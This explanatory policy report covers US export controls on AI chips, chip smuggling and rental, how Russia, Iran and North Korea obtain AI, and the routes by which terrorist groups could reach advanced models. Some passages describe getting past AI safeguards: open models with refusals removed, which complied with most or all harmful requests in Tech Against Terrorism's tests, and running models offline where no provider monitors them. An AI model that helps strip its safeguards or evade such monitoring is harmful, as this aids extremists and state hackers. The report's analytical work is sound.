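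A case in Texas, made public a month later, involved at least $160 million of H100s and H200s, or about 6,000 chips at the time's prices. Prosecutors said workers had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand. The owner of the company that bought the chips pleaded guilty.

The Super Micro case of March 2026, in which the defendants allegedly showed inspectors replica servers, is much bigger, involving about $2.5 billion of servers sold to one company in Southeast Asia. Prosecutors allege that at least $510 million worth went on to China within a few weeks in spring 2025. An eight-chip server costs roughly $300,000 to $500,000, so $2.5 billion would buy between 40,000 and 67,000 chips.

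Megaspeed, a Singapore company, is harder to classify. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that US officials suspect it of passing on Nvidia chips. Press reports in 2025 put its purchases of Nvidia hardware at between $2 billion and $4.6 billion, and the higher figure could mean more than 100,000 chips. Megaspeed also rented computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia to Chinese customers, which was not clearly illegal. The dispute is about how many of the chips stayed in those data centres. Nvidia said in 2025 that it had found no evidence of diversion.

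Nobody knows how many chips smugglers have moved, because successful smuggling leaves no public record. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand smuggled chips had reached China in 2024. Its middle estimate was 140,000, more than xAI had in its first Colossus cluster. The range is too wide to show whether enforcement is improving, but even its lower end is 25 times the number in the Florida case.

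None of these cases involves a buyer in another embargoed state. Russia, Iran and North Korea do get advanced chips, but in much smaller numbers.

### Rented chips

Renting chips was easier than smuggling them because it seemed to be legal. According to WilmerHale, BIS had advised that export rules don't cover the sale of computing power. Chinese companies could therefore use chips in Malaysia that they could not buy. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) links this to a jump in chip imports by Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand, which regularly began to rank among the top ten importers.

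The Wall Street Journal reported two examples in 2025. In one, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives holding AI training data. Their employer had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips there, which would total 38 million TPP if each had eight H100s. In the other, an Indonesian telecoms company bought 32 racks of Nvidia's Blackwell chips for about $100 million, for use by a Shanghai AI company. Each rack has 72 chips and about 2.6 million TPP, so the 32 racks total about 83 million.

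### The remote-access rule

Under BIS's rule of 19 November 2026, anyone supplying advanced chips to a data centre outside the United States needs a licence if they know that the data centre gives, or will give, companies from D:5 or Macau access to more than 12 million TPP. National Law Review converts this to 758 H100s or H200s, 334 of the newer B200s, or five Blackwell racks. The Malaysian deal would have been about three times the threshold and the Indonesian one about seven times.

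BIS says the control is meant to stop companies from training advanced models, and the threshold roughly fits that aim. With 750 H100s running at 40 per cent of their peak speed, a developer would need more than ten years to reach 10²⁶ operations, the level at which the diffusion rule controlled a model's weights. The same chips could do the computation used to train DeepSeek V3 in about four months. The threshold therefore rules out training a frontier model of 2026 but allows training one that was among the best in the world at the end of 2024.

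The rule also covers "linked data centers", meaning sites whose networks let them work as one, so a provider can't avoid it by splitting a customer's chips between two buildings. A customer could still rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected providers. This would work poorly for training one large model but well for running many copies of a trained one.

As with chip sales, a customer's nationality depends on where it or its ultimate parent is headquartered. Katten explains that the rule also covers a customer from elsewhere that trains models for a company from an embargoed state or provides models to one. Without this provision, a Chinese company could pay a Singaporean one to do the training.

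Suppliers have to find all this out by getting information on how the data centre checks its customers, including who owns or controls them. If the data centre refuses or can't answer, the law presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use until the supplier resolves the doubt. The duty continues after the sale. A data centre that starts serving Chinese customers above the threshold two years later needs a licence to do so, even if it bought the chips second-hand. Those that already had such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one.

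BIS also reinterpreted an older control. Since 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send chips abroad "for an entity" from D:5 or Macau. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the bureau now says the control has always covered exports to any data centre where such an entity uses more than half of the computing power. This test has no 12 million threshold, so it can cover a small data centre with one big Chinese customer. The bureau wants companies that broke the rule under this interpretation to report themselves.

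Lawyers doubt that this will hold up. It contradicts the earlier advice on cloud services, and Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past deals contestable. WilmerHale points out that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers from Congress to regulate remote access. A court could infer from that support that BIS doesn't have those powers yet.

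The rule has a large gap inside the United States. National Law Review notes that a Chinese company can rent 10,000 chips in Virginia without triggering this control, because the chips have never been exported. The gap is less serious because American officials can investigate a provider in Virginia much more easily than one in Johor, but the Chinese company gets the same computing power.

### The exception for recommender systems

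Chips used only for "commercial recommender systems", which choose the product, video or post to show a user, don't count towards the threshold. Systems that generate new text, images or software don't qualify. The supplier has to file a report naming the customer and the amount of computing power. Katten warns that the rule's introduction seems to give existing providers only 90 days before they need a licence anyway, so it isn't clear how far companies can rely on the exception.

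BIS says recommender systems don't pose the same threat to national security. That is reasonable, although the same chips could run a language model the next day, and the bureau would depend on the data centre to notice. The exception also shows which customers officials had in mind. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, and Alibaba, which owns the Southeast Asian shopping site Lazada, could plausibly use 750 H100s to recommend videos and products to people abroad, while no company from Cuba or South Sudan has a comparable business.

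### Could anyone but China reach the threshold?

The cost wouldn't stop many of them. At $2 to $3 an hour per chip, a typical price in 2025, renting 758 H100s for a year costs between $13 million and $20 million. An Iranian ministry, a Venezuelan oil company or North Korea's hackers could afford that.

Russia has the most plausible customers. Yandex, its largest internet company, built three supercomputers in 2021 with about 3,800 A100s between them, or 19 million TPP. Sber, a state-controlled bank, also trains large language models. Both could use more than 750 H100s if they found a willing provider in, for example, Kazakhstan. The new rule adds little for Sber, which has been under full American financial sanctions since 2022, so few foreign providers would risk dealing with it. The rule could affect Yandex more.

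Nebius, a cloud company in Amsterdam, shows how much the headquarters test matters. It was part of the same group as Yandex until 2024, when the Dutch parent company sold the Russian business. It now rents out Nvidia chips as a Dutch company.

No company from the other 20 embargoed states is known to have trained a model on that scale. Broad American embargoes already forbid most dealings with Iran, North Korea and Cuba, whatever the number of chips. A small state that got around those embargoes would also have little reason to exceed the new threshold, which is far above what it would need for weapons research or cyberattacks with an existing model. It could rent 700 H100s, enough to run 43 copies of a trillion-weight model on two servers each.

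### The countries in between

The November rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the buyer is. About 600 million people live in these countries, where BIS describes the risk of diversion as higher than normal. The number of countries for which exporters need a licence rose from about 40 to about 45, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). Roughly half of them are not under an American arms embargo.

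The licence requirement has no threshold like the 12 million TPP for data centres, so a university in Jakarta that wants a single server with eight H100s would ordinarily need a licence. Officials will consider each application case by case, and National Law Review (2026) reports that they will look at how good the country's own export controls are and how well it cooperates with BIS, neither of which the university can influence.

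Companies with American headquarters or an American parent don't need the licence, as long as the exporter files a monthly report on each transaction. Microsoft can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for one to get the same chips. The security argument for this exemption is that American companies are easier to punish and have more to lose. The exemption also gives them a commercial advantage in five growing markets.

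Buyers in the United Arab Emirates can be more confident of getting chips than buyers in Singapore. Most shipments to the Emirates need a licence, but officials start from a presumption of approval, and buyers on an approved list need no licence. Holland & Knight counts this as a new requirement, while Legal 500 says it preserves the favourable treatment the country received in July 2026.

Some of the burden falls on data centres in countries with no licence requirement. Operators in Norway or Japan must now identify their customers' customers, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that existing contracts may not entitle them to ask. The rule also tightens checks on foreign factories that make advanced chips for outside designers, to keep Chinese designers from using them. Holland & Knight expects immediate disruption for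 some Israeli designers, because Israel isn't in the country groups whose companies can qualify as "authorized".

Governments of intermediary countries face threats as well. If a country tolerates evasion, BIS may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the export rules, and the Commerce Secretary can add more countries to the five. Malaysia had already begun requiring permits for exports of American AI chips in July 2025. In November 2026 its trade minister said that data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and electricity use (The Vanguard USA, 2026). Malaysia is building part of the registry that the United States doesn't have, mainly to reassure Washington about customers from China.

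### Licensing sales to China

In January 2026, ten months before these new burdens on Malaysia, the Trump administration made it easier to sell chips directly to China. Its rule (Federal Register, 2026) ended the presumption that officials would refuse licences for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The change covers Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X, which has a TPP of 20,919. BIS expected about 100 more licence applications a year.

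The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 but 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80, so a single eight-chip server can hold a trillion-weight model. The H200 is one generation behind Blackwell, whose B200 has more than twice the TPP.

The exporter has to meet several conditions:

- American customers must not have to wait longer for their chips because of the sale, or lose factory capacity to it.
- Total shipments of the product to China and Macau can't exceed half of what American customers have received.
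- An independent American laboratory must test samples to confirm that the chips are no better than the application claims.
- The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers, and the applicant must list any remote users from Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela.

The cap on H200 exports to China can be generous. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American customers, it could have applied to send up to 500,000 to China. By comparison, the diffusion rule would have allowed licenses for up to 50,000 H100s to Poland over three years.

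In practice the sales were limited. Nvidia said on its November earnings call that it had stopped selling licensed H200s to China, and it has told investors to expect no revenue from there. But the rule remains in force, and together with the November rule it produces some odd results:

| Purchase | Licence needed? | How officials judge it |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese company buys H200s from the US for Shanghai | Yes | Case by case, if it meets the conditions |
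| Chinese company buys B200s for Shanghai | Yes | Presumption of denial |
| Chinese company buys H200s for its Irish subsidiary | Yes | Presumption of denial |
| Chinese company rents 1,000 B200s in a large Norwegian data centre | Yes, for the supplier or operator | Case by case |
| Chinese company rents 1,000 B200s in Virginia | Not under the November rule | |
| Malaysian company buys eight H100s for Kuala Lumpur | Yes | Case by case |
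| American company buys 1,000 B200s for its site in Malaysia | No, but the exporter reports it | |

A Chinese company thus has a better chance of getting H200s in Shanghai, where American inspectors have almost no access, than in Ireland, where they could visit. It can also apply to rent chips in Norway that BIS would almost certainly not let it buy. BIS hasn't said how it will judge rental applications, so it could still refuse nearly all of them.

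The January rule is hard to reconcile with denial in the ordinary sense. A nuclear supplier that thought a country too dangerous to have enriched uranium wouldn't sell it any, even after serving domestic customers. The half-share cap and supply conditions protect an American lead over China, but would make little sense if the aim were to keep the capability out of China altogether.

The rule looks more like the other half of the nuclear system, in which suppliers sell to a state that promises to use the goods properly and keep them from others. On that view, China is a customer that must give assurances, and the list of remote users is meant to keep its data centres from serving Iran or North Korea. The policy is coherent, but the assurances are weak. The laboratory tests the chips before they leave the United States, and the rule provides for no equivalent of the International Atomic Energy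 Agency to check what happens to them in Shanghai.

Congress may soon limit this policy. The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. Its Senate sponsor, Republican Jim Banks, tried last year to give American companies priority in buying advanced chips, but Nvidia, with White House support, got that measure removed from the annual defence bill. The new act was cleared for this year's defence bill on 3 December 2026, alongside the Chip Security Act, which covers chip tracking.

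President Trump also opposes selling Blackwells to China, and officials already apply a presumption of denial to licence applications for such sales. The act would mainly stop the administration from reversing this policy by publishing a new rule, as it did for the H200. Its provisions on remote access could also give the November rule the legal basis that lawyers say it lacks. According to Eastland, the act would leave H200 sales possible.

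### Rogue states or competition with China?

Critics can argue that the language of rogue states and terrorism is a cover for competition with China. Morrison Foerster describes the controls since 2022 as part of a geopolitical effort to limit the computing power available to Chinese companies. Suspected diversion put the five new countries on the licence list, and the known large cases involve China. The 12 million threshold matters to companies that train large models, and the January conditions are about staying ahead.

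The word "cover" is a little unfair to officials and legislators, who talk about China openly. Senator Elizabeth Warren summed up this year's bills as "Don't send chips to China, don't send equipment to make those chips to China". BIS's press release on the November rule, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule's purpose as preventing evasion of existing restrictions and doesn't mention terrorists. The criticism better fits people who justify these rules by citing the danger from terrorists. Hendrycks and colleagues, who want to keep chips from rogue actors, rely mainly on deterrence against China.

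The other reading is that a single list is the only practical way to run the controls. Chips are easy to resell, and a seller often knows only the next buyer. A Chinese buyer could order through a front company in Minsk if the rules covered only China, and Iran and North Korea could buy from a dealer in Shenzhen if China were left off. Renting access to chips creates the same problem, and BIS now treats it as another form of diversion, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026). Adding 20 small markets to the list costs exporters almost nothing, because they had few customers there.

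This explains why the list is so long. The January requirement to name remote users from Iran and North Korea also shows that officials do worry about chips in China serving other embargoed states. But that worry doesn't explain where BIS set the threshold. A threshold low enough to close every route to a small pariah state would force data centres to investigate thousands of small customers. The one BIS chose leaves those customers alone and catches companies, most of them Chinese, that train large models.

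## How do Russia, Iran and North Korea get advanced AI?

Russia buys AI chips through traders in other countries, at least one of which has delivered enough to train a large model. Outsiders know much less about the chips in Iran and North Korea. All three countries are in Country Group D:5, the American list of arms-embargoed countries, but their hackers and propagandists also use ChatGPT, Gemini and similar services, which they can do with an account and no chips of their own.

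### Russia

The largest documented supply went through India. *How Mumbai drugmaker is helping Putin get Nvidia AI chips* (Lin, Srivastava et al., 2024) used trade data to show that Shreya Life Sciences, a pharmaceutical company, exported 1,111 of Dell's most advanced servers to Russia between April and August 2024. It found specifications for 998 of them, all of which contained H100s. Tom's Hardware traces the servers to Malaysia and names two Russian buyers, Main Chain and I.S. American and European rules restrict such servers, but the exports were legal in India, according to TechSpot.

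The 998 servers held eight chips each, or about 8,000 H100s in total. That is half the number Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B and more than ten times the threshold in the American remote-access rule. A developer with all of them in one cluster could have done the training computation for DeepSeek V3 in about 11 days and reached 10²⁶ operations in about a year. But both buyers were trading companies, which may have resold the servers to many customers.

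Russia has developers who could use a cluster of that size. The bank Sber published the weights of a model with about 700 billion parameters in late 2025. But Russia has no factory that can make AI chips, and TSMC stopped making Russian-designed processors in 2022.

A newer route runs through Hong Kong. *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline*, published in November 2026 by WireScreen, which sells data on Chinese firms, describes a reseller called Foshan Runli Technology. Since November 2025 Runli has advertised restricted Nvidia hardware dozens of times on a Russian-language Telegram channel. On 12 October 2026 it offered 80 servers with Nvidia's Blackwell-generation B300 chips. It said the servers were in Malaysia and would go to Russia through Hong Kong.

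Resellers sometimes advertise goods they don't have. Trade data shows that Runli shipped semiconductors and servers to Russian companies over the past three years, but not who made the processors. TechRadar's *A Chinese reseller is pitching Nvidia B300 servers stored in Malaysia* reports that WireScreen couldn't confirm a single shipment of restricted Nvidia chips. WireScreen did identify one customer, PSK Patriot, an electronics firm in St Petersburg that says it supplies Russian defence orders. The European Union sanctioned the firm in October 2026.

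These amounts are small next to the 100,000 H100s in xAI's first Colossus cluster, the frontier data centre used for comparison in the table. The last row is the median estimate for smuggling to China in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), more than 80 times the Indian shipments.

| Supply | Chips | Share of a 100,000-H100 cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Servers from India to Russia, April to August 2024 | 8,000 H100s | 8% |
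| Yandex's three supercomputers, built in 2021 | 3,800 A100s | 1.2% by TPP |
| Runli's offer of October 2026, delivery unconfirmed | 640 B300s | 0.6% by number, more by TPP |
| Smuggled to China through 2025 | 660,000 H100 equivalents | 660% |

Russian weapons can use much weaker chips. In the wreck of an S-71M cruise missile, Ukrainian military intelligence found a Jetson Orin NX, an Nvidia computer module for robots and cameras. Dagens PS's *Nvidia-chip hittat i rysk kryssningsrobot trots sanktionerna* reports that the module was part of the optical targeting system and could process images in the last phase of flight. Nvidia rates it at up to 100 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is at most 800. An H100 has about 20 times that, and the American AI chip thresholds start at 1,600.

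Nvidia began making the module after leaving Russia in 2022, so a reseller must have supplied it. Since that year, American rules have restricted Russia's access to a much wider range of electronics than AI chips, but ordinary components are hard to police. Cybernews' *Russia smuggles in sanctioned Western tech disguised as sex toys* describes a Shenzhen company that presents itself as a maker of adult toys and sent a Russian importer 30 shipments of motors, circuits and other parts worth about $426,000.

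Russian operators reach American AI services by hiding their location. OpenAI blocks Russia, but the operators of a fake Israeli think tank got in through VPNs, which disguise a user's location, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts posing as a fake Israeli think tank*. They used ChatGPT to write posts promoting the think tank's site and to remove wording that might mark them as Russian speakers. Few people saw the posts, and OpenAI banned the accounts in August 2026.

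Another Russian operation had more success, though AI contributed little to it. Its operators set up a fake research centre in Latin America and hired local staff who apparently did not know they were working for Russians, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*. They also posed as a Peruvian education authority and persuaded schools to hold events about Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews during the Second World War. A Polish member of the European Parliament reacted publicly. OpenAI put the operation on the second-highest level of a six-level scale of impact. The operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports for their superiors, according to KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), and making fake material with AI was a minority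 of their work.

In cyberattacks, Russian hackers mostly use AI to hide their work. The May 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* describes two programs that hackers with suspected links to Russia used against Ukrainian organisations. Each contains harmless filler code, written by a language model, that makes the harmful part harder to spot. One program checks the computer's daylight saving status 32 times just to add filler.

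### Iran

No reliable public figure exists for the number of AI chips in Iran, and recent American cases against Iranian buyers mostly involve other goods. Dawn's *US sanctions Iranian buyers of military technology* (2026) describes a network that bought spectrum analysers and security detection devices for Iran's defence sector. The network built websites that imitated those of real American companies and received its shipments in Dubai.

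American officials also say that SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, sent chipmaking tools to Iran's military. According to 3DTested, the transfers took place before the United States and Israel began their war in February 2026. One official said the tools could help make any electronics that need chips. The tools would not bring Iran close to making its own AI chips, because SMIC has far more equipment and still trails TSMC by years. But Iran's military may need only simpler chips for its missiles and drones.

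There is much better evidence that Iran has access to foreign AI models. In September 2026 Google reported that APT42, a hacking group with probable ties to Iran's Revolutionary Guards, was using language models, including Gemini, more widely. According to the Israeli news site ynet, the group uses them to research targets, write deceptive emails and build attack infrastructure. Its members have also tried to reverse-engineer software licence checks. Iranian propagandists use language models to write detailed prompts for image generators, specifying even the lighting and skin texture, to create convincing portraits for fake social media accounts.

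OpenAI's October report describes an Iranian operation that invented seven journalists. The operators used ChatGPT to polish articles, mostly about the war between the United States and Iran, and to write pitches to editors. About a dozen real outlets published nearly 100 of the articles between July 2025 and October 2026. OpenAI thought the operators looked like a commercial firm working for hire but couldn't identify the firm. Rules about embargoed governments fit this case poorly, since OpenAI's customer may have been a small private business.

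### North Korea

North Korea's known hardware is modest. A 2025 report by South Korea's Institute for National Security Strategy found North Korean researchers using Nvidia gaming cards for work on face recognition and speech, according to Patrick's *North Korea weaponizes banned Nvidia GPUs in push to steal more crypto*. The article calls the card an "RTX 2700". Nvidia never sold a card with that name, so it probably means the RTX 2070 of 2018, which has a TPP of about 1,000. A defector quoted in NK Insider's *Overseas experts worry how North Korea might use AI* said the country's AI work is held back by a lack of high-performance hardware, internet access and international exchange. North Korea's own government causes much of the lack of internet access.

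North Korea's best-known use of AI is job fraud. Thousands of its IT workers pose as other nationalities, take remote jobs at foreign companies and send their pay home. 38 North's *North Korea’s Integration of AI Across Cyber, Economic, and Military Domains* (2026) describes one worker's interview with an AI-focused organisation. He copied the live subtitles into a language model, which gave him answers to the technical questions. About 20 other companies showed interest in him that day, all for jobs in AI development. Since the third quarter of 2025, such workers have also used deepfake images and altered voices more often.

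AI may matter more here than in the Russian campaigns. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that some of these workers could not write basic code or communicate professionally in English without its model Claude, yet held jobs that required both. If so, Claude let North Korea use people it could not have used before.

The scheme can also give North Korea the technology itself. According to 38 North, some workers have permission to steal intellectual property from their employers, and some seek out AI companies. Chip rules would not stop an employee from copying training methods or code, and the companies could easily mistake the theft for ordinary work.

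North Korean hackers use AI to find weaknesses in software. Google saw the group APT45 send thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known vulnerabilities and test code for exploiting them. Google's analysts think the resulting collection of attack tools would have been impractical to manage without AI.

### Renting, stealing and downloading

Rented computing power is the least documented route for all three countries, partly because a data centre's operator might never learn who is behind a front company that rents from it. Hackers can also steal computing power. Google reported in September 2026 that a Chinese group had run open-weight models on its victims' cloud accounts. The group paid nothing, and the companies that monitor commercial models could not see its prompts. North Korea's hackers already break into cloud systems, so they could do the same.

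Open-weight models need very little hardware for work of this kind. A gaming card with 24 gigabytes of memory can hold a model with 40 billion weights at half a byte each. In *THE OFFLINE TURN*, the pseudonymous blogger cyberwarrior76 claims that Kimsuky, a North Korean espionage group, has moved its AI use offline, where no company keeps a log. This is weak evidence about Kimsuky, but the method is cheap and obvious.

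### What have the controls achieved?

The controls have probably kept these countries' supplies small. Nobody has reported a Russian, Iranian or North Korean cluster close in size to the leading American ones. It is less clear how much the controls contributed, because all three countries have much smaller AI industries than China and would have bought fewer chips even without the controls.

Export controls have caused some delay. Nvidia released the H100 in 2022, and large shipments were reaching Russia by spring 2024. It began shipping the B300 in 2025, and Runli was offering it to Russian buyers by September 2026. These cases suggest a lag of one to two years, though the second depends on whether Runli really had the chips.

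The controls' effect on price is harder to judge. The Indian servers cost an average of $260,000, according to TechSpot, which is no more than a legal buyer would have paid. The Russian trading companies may have added a large margin, though. By April 2026, an eight-chip B300 server cost about $1 million on China's grey market, twice the top of the usual range for a legal eight-chip server. If Russian buyers pay similar prices, the controls now add a lot to their costs.

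The November rule may raise the price again. On the day it took effect, Runli warned Russian customers that having chips in Malaysia or Hong Kong "no longer guarantees" legal re-export. Sending them on to Russia already required a licence that officials would almost certainly have refused, but most buyers now also need a licence to get the chips into Malaysia. Runli had a reason to exaggerate the difficulty, since it could justify higher prices.

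None of the recorded uses depended on large numbers of controlled chips. The missile used a module below the control thresholds, and the hackers, job applicants and propagandists mostly used models on American companies' servers. Account bans affected these users more directly than chip controls did, but often only temporarily. OpenAI exposed a Russian operation called Stop News in 2024. OpenAI's *Operation "Stop News"* (October 2025) reported that the operation had resumed and was also making videos with other companies' AI tools.

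This record is lopsided, though, because AI companies can report only what happens on their own services. It therefore covers many accounts and few chips. If an Iranian ministry gave up on training a model because it couldn't get the hardware, no threat report would mention it. The absence of a strong Iranian or North Korean model is consistent with effective controls, but a shortage of money and engineers could also explain it.

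AI has not clearly transformed what these governments can do. Google said in February 2026 that it had not yet seen state hackers or influence operators achieve breakthrough capabilities, according to Frontier Enterprise's *Chinese, Iranian hackers keep using AI to boost activities, says Google*. In May Google found what it believed was the first AI-developed attack on a previously unknown software flaw, but criminals were behind it. If AI only speeds up existing operations, blocking access to it would slow them but not stop them.

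Supporters of chip controls can instead argue from the same evidence that a state unable to train or run good models of its own has to use someone else's, which lets a company watch it. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that the Russians in the Latin American case were using AI to do less work, and that this helped get them caught. That benefit lasts only while the best available models run on a company's servers. Any of these governments can already download a trillion-weight model such as Mistral Large 4, and the 998 servers that went to Russia in 2024 could run nearly 500 copies of it, using two servers per copy.

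## How could terrorist groups get advanced AI, and what would it add?

A terrorist group can open an account with an AI company, as Russian and Iranian propagandists do. It can also download an open-weight model, rent computing power to run a larger one, steal the weights of a closed model, get help from a friendly state, or train its own. The table gives rough costs, based on the 2025 rental price of $2 to $3 an hour for an H100 chip, and shows how far each proposed nonproliferation measure reaches.

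| Route | Rough cost | Public cases | Chip controls | Security for weights | Model safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary account | Free, or about $20 a month | Dozens | No effect | No effect | Main defence |
| Open-weight model | A gaming computer for a small model, $600,000 or more in servers for a trillion weights | None well documented | Slight effect | Only before release | Weak |
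| Rented computing power | $770 to $1,150 a day for 16 H100s | None known | Only with a much lower threshold | Only before release | Weak |
| Stolen weights | Perhaps $1 million, plus chips to run the model | None known | Slight effect | Main defence | No effect |
| Sympathetic state | The state's consent | None known for AI models | Limit what the state can give | Some effect | No effect |
| Own model | $4 million to $6.5 million in computing, plus experts | None known | Main defence | Protects training methods | No effect |

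The three cheapest routes don't require a terrorist group to own any controlled chips. The group can open an account with an AI company and use a model that runs on the company's chips, rent a server from a cloud company, or run a small open-weight model on a gaming graphics card from an ordinary shop.

### Accounts, downloads and rented chips

A militant needs an email address and perhaps a payment card to open an account with an AI company. The company has to notice this dangerous customer among hundreds of millions before it can close the account. American law makes it a crime to knowingly provide services to a designated terrorist organisation, but a company that sees a new account in Nigeria can't easily tell whether it belongs to a student or a militant.

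Subscription fees have not kept extremists from using commercial AI. DW reports that some have shared the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions through messaging channels. Former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group whose use of AI Juelich studied, described paid subscriptions on several platforms. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports that contacts outside Nigeria linked to Islamic State helped to manage them.

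Accounts do help the police by leaving records. In September 2025 two young men in Belgium tried to make explosives to attack a prominent public figure, and their internet searches gave them away, according to Europol's *European Union Terrorism Situation and Trend Report 2026* (2026). A long conversation with an AI service could reveal even more about a plot, if the company notices it and reports it.

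A downloaded model leaves no such record with a company. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a July 2026 brief from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, counts 368,944 text-generating models on the model-sharing site Hugging Face on 26 May 2026. Many of these are modified copies of the same few models, so the real choice is smaller, but a group needs only one good model. An offline model is also useful where internet access is poor. Only about 13 per cent of people in Chad, where Boko Haram also operates, were online in 2025.

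The obstacles to running a model offline are quality and practical skill. A model that fits on a gaming card is much weaker than the best closed models, and the two eight-chip servers that can hold a trillion weights are expensive and hard to run in a forest camp. Former Boko Haram members named Meta AI and DeepSeek among their tools, and Meta and DeepSeek have both published model weights. However, the subscriptions, blocked accounts and refusals they described suggest that they used online services. If another group has started running models offline, outsiders would probably learn of it only by capturing the computer.

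Safeguards built into open models do little to stop terrorist groups, because users can remove them. *AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (2026), a press release from Tech Against Terrorism, a London non-profit that works against terrorist use of the internet, includes tests of two open models whose refusals had been removed. One complied with 89 per cent of requests and the other with all of them. The organisation wants action on how people distribute and test open models, not a ban, and wants governments to track the versions without refusals. Hosting sites could also take these versions down, which would deter casual users but wouldn't affect anyone who already had a copy.

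Renting chips makes the largest open models affordable. Sixteen H100s cost between $770 and $1,150 a day to rent at 2025 prices, and the group could stop paying when it had its answers. The American remote-access rule wouldn't apply, because its threshold is about 47 times higher than sixteen H100s and it covers only customers from Macau and embargoed states, which don't include Nigeria. The obstacles are the cloud company's customer checks, sanctions law and the payment trail. No terrorist group is publicly known to have done this.

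Governments could make cloud companies verify everyone who rents even one server. This would be the chip control most relevant to terrorism, but it would burden a very large number of honest customers, and a terrorist group could still recruit someone with a clean record to rent the server.

### Theft, sponsors and home-made models

Stealing model weights from outside a company takes skills that terrorist groups haven't shown. Nobody has confidently attributed a destructive cyberattack to a terrorist organisation, though experts have warned of such attacks since at least the 2000s. RAND estimates that an attack at its third security level costs up to $1 million. A wealthy group could pay that, but it would have to find hackers willing to work for it.

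Theft by an insider is more plausible. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas in 1995, recruited scientists and engineers. A US Senate inquiry that year found that cult members, including a Mitsubishi Heavy Industries employee, had entered a company site and copied restricted files. An AI company could also have a sympathiser on its staff. The main defences are vetting and limits on who can copy the weights. If the weights were stolen anyway, chip controls would have to keep the group from getting the couple of servers needed to run them.

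Terrorists could also benefit from a theft they had nothing to do with. If an employee or a criminal published stolen weights, any group could download them without having to risk a break-in. Protecting weights could therefore help prevent terrorism even if no terrorist ever tries to steal them.

State sponsors already give armed groups advanced weapons. Iran has long supplied Hezbollah, which now uses drones and precision-guided munitions. No state is known to have given a terrorist group a nuclear weapon, probably because the donor would lose control of it and could expect terrible retaliation if others traced it. Copied model weights may be impossible to trace, so the threat of retaliation deters states less from sharing them than from sharing a bomb.

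But most of the likely sponsors have little to offer. Iran and North Korea aren't known to have a model better than those anyone can download, so the most useful things they could give are chips, money or trained people. Chip controls help a little by limiting the sponsors' supply of chips. In Nigeria the outside help came from other jihadists, who brought laptops and taught commanders to use commercial services. Security Council Resolution 1540 is of limited use here because it wasn't written for AI models.

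A terrorist group would need hundreds of chips only if it trained its own model. Renting 750 H100s to match the computation used to train DeepSeek V3 would cost between $4.3 million and $6.5 million, before salaries, data and failed experiments. Islamic State, which raised hundreds of millions of dollars a year at its height, could have afforded this, but it would have struggled to hire enough good engineers and keep them working undisturbed for months.

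A terrorist group that trained its own model from scratch would end up with a worse one than it could download for free. CSIS expects terrorist organisations to rely overwhelmingly on commercial models and open-source tools. A group that wanted a customised model could retrain an open one on far fewer chips. Chip controls are therefore most effective against training from scratch, the route terrorists have the least reason to take.

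### When would the expensive routes matter?

Stealing a closed model becomes attractive when it can do something dangerous that no open model can, and its developer reliably stops customers from using that ability. In 2026, developers often fail to stop customers from getting help with ordinary weapons, so a group that can get useful answers through an account has little reason to steal the model.

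If companies made their services hard to misuse, determined groups would first turn to open models they could download, and would try theft only if those weren't good enough. Open models usually trail closed ones by months, which limits how long a stolen copy would offer an advantage. But a group planning one attack may need the model for only a few weeks, so theft could be dangerous even if the gap is short.

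Chips could also matter if a group wanted to run a cyberattack with thousands of AI agents at once, which would need a lot of computing power. A cloud provider could notice this, and the cost of the attack would rise with each added agent. No terrorist group is known to have tried it, and criminals who already make money from hacking are better placed to do so.

Biological weapons are the most worrying case because they might take little computing power to develop and could do enormous harm. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a cult like Aum Shinrikyo could do far worse with AI to guide it. Aum is a good test of this argument because it wanted mass casualties and had money and trained scientists, yet its attempts at biological weapons failed. AI could have supplied some of what was missing if the cult lacked knowledge, but its effect is less clear if the cult lacked laboratory skill, organisation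 or patience.

### What terrorists have used AI for

Official and research sources record many terrorist uses of AI in 2025 and 2026, most of them ordinary. Europol found that terrorists and violent extremists in the European Union used image, audio and video generators to make propaganda, and chatbots to spread it and recruit people. They also used AI for preliminary research into attacks, though Europol doesn't report how often.

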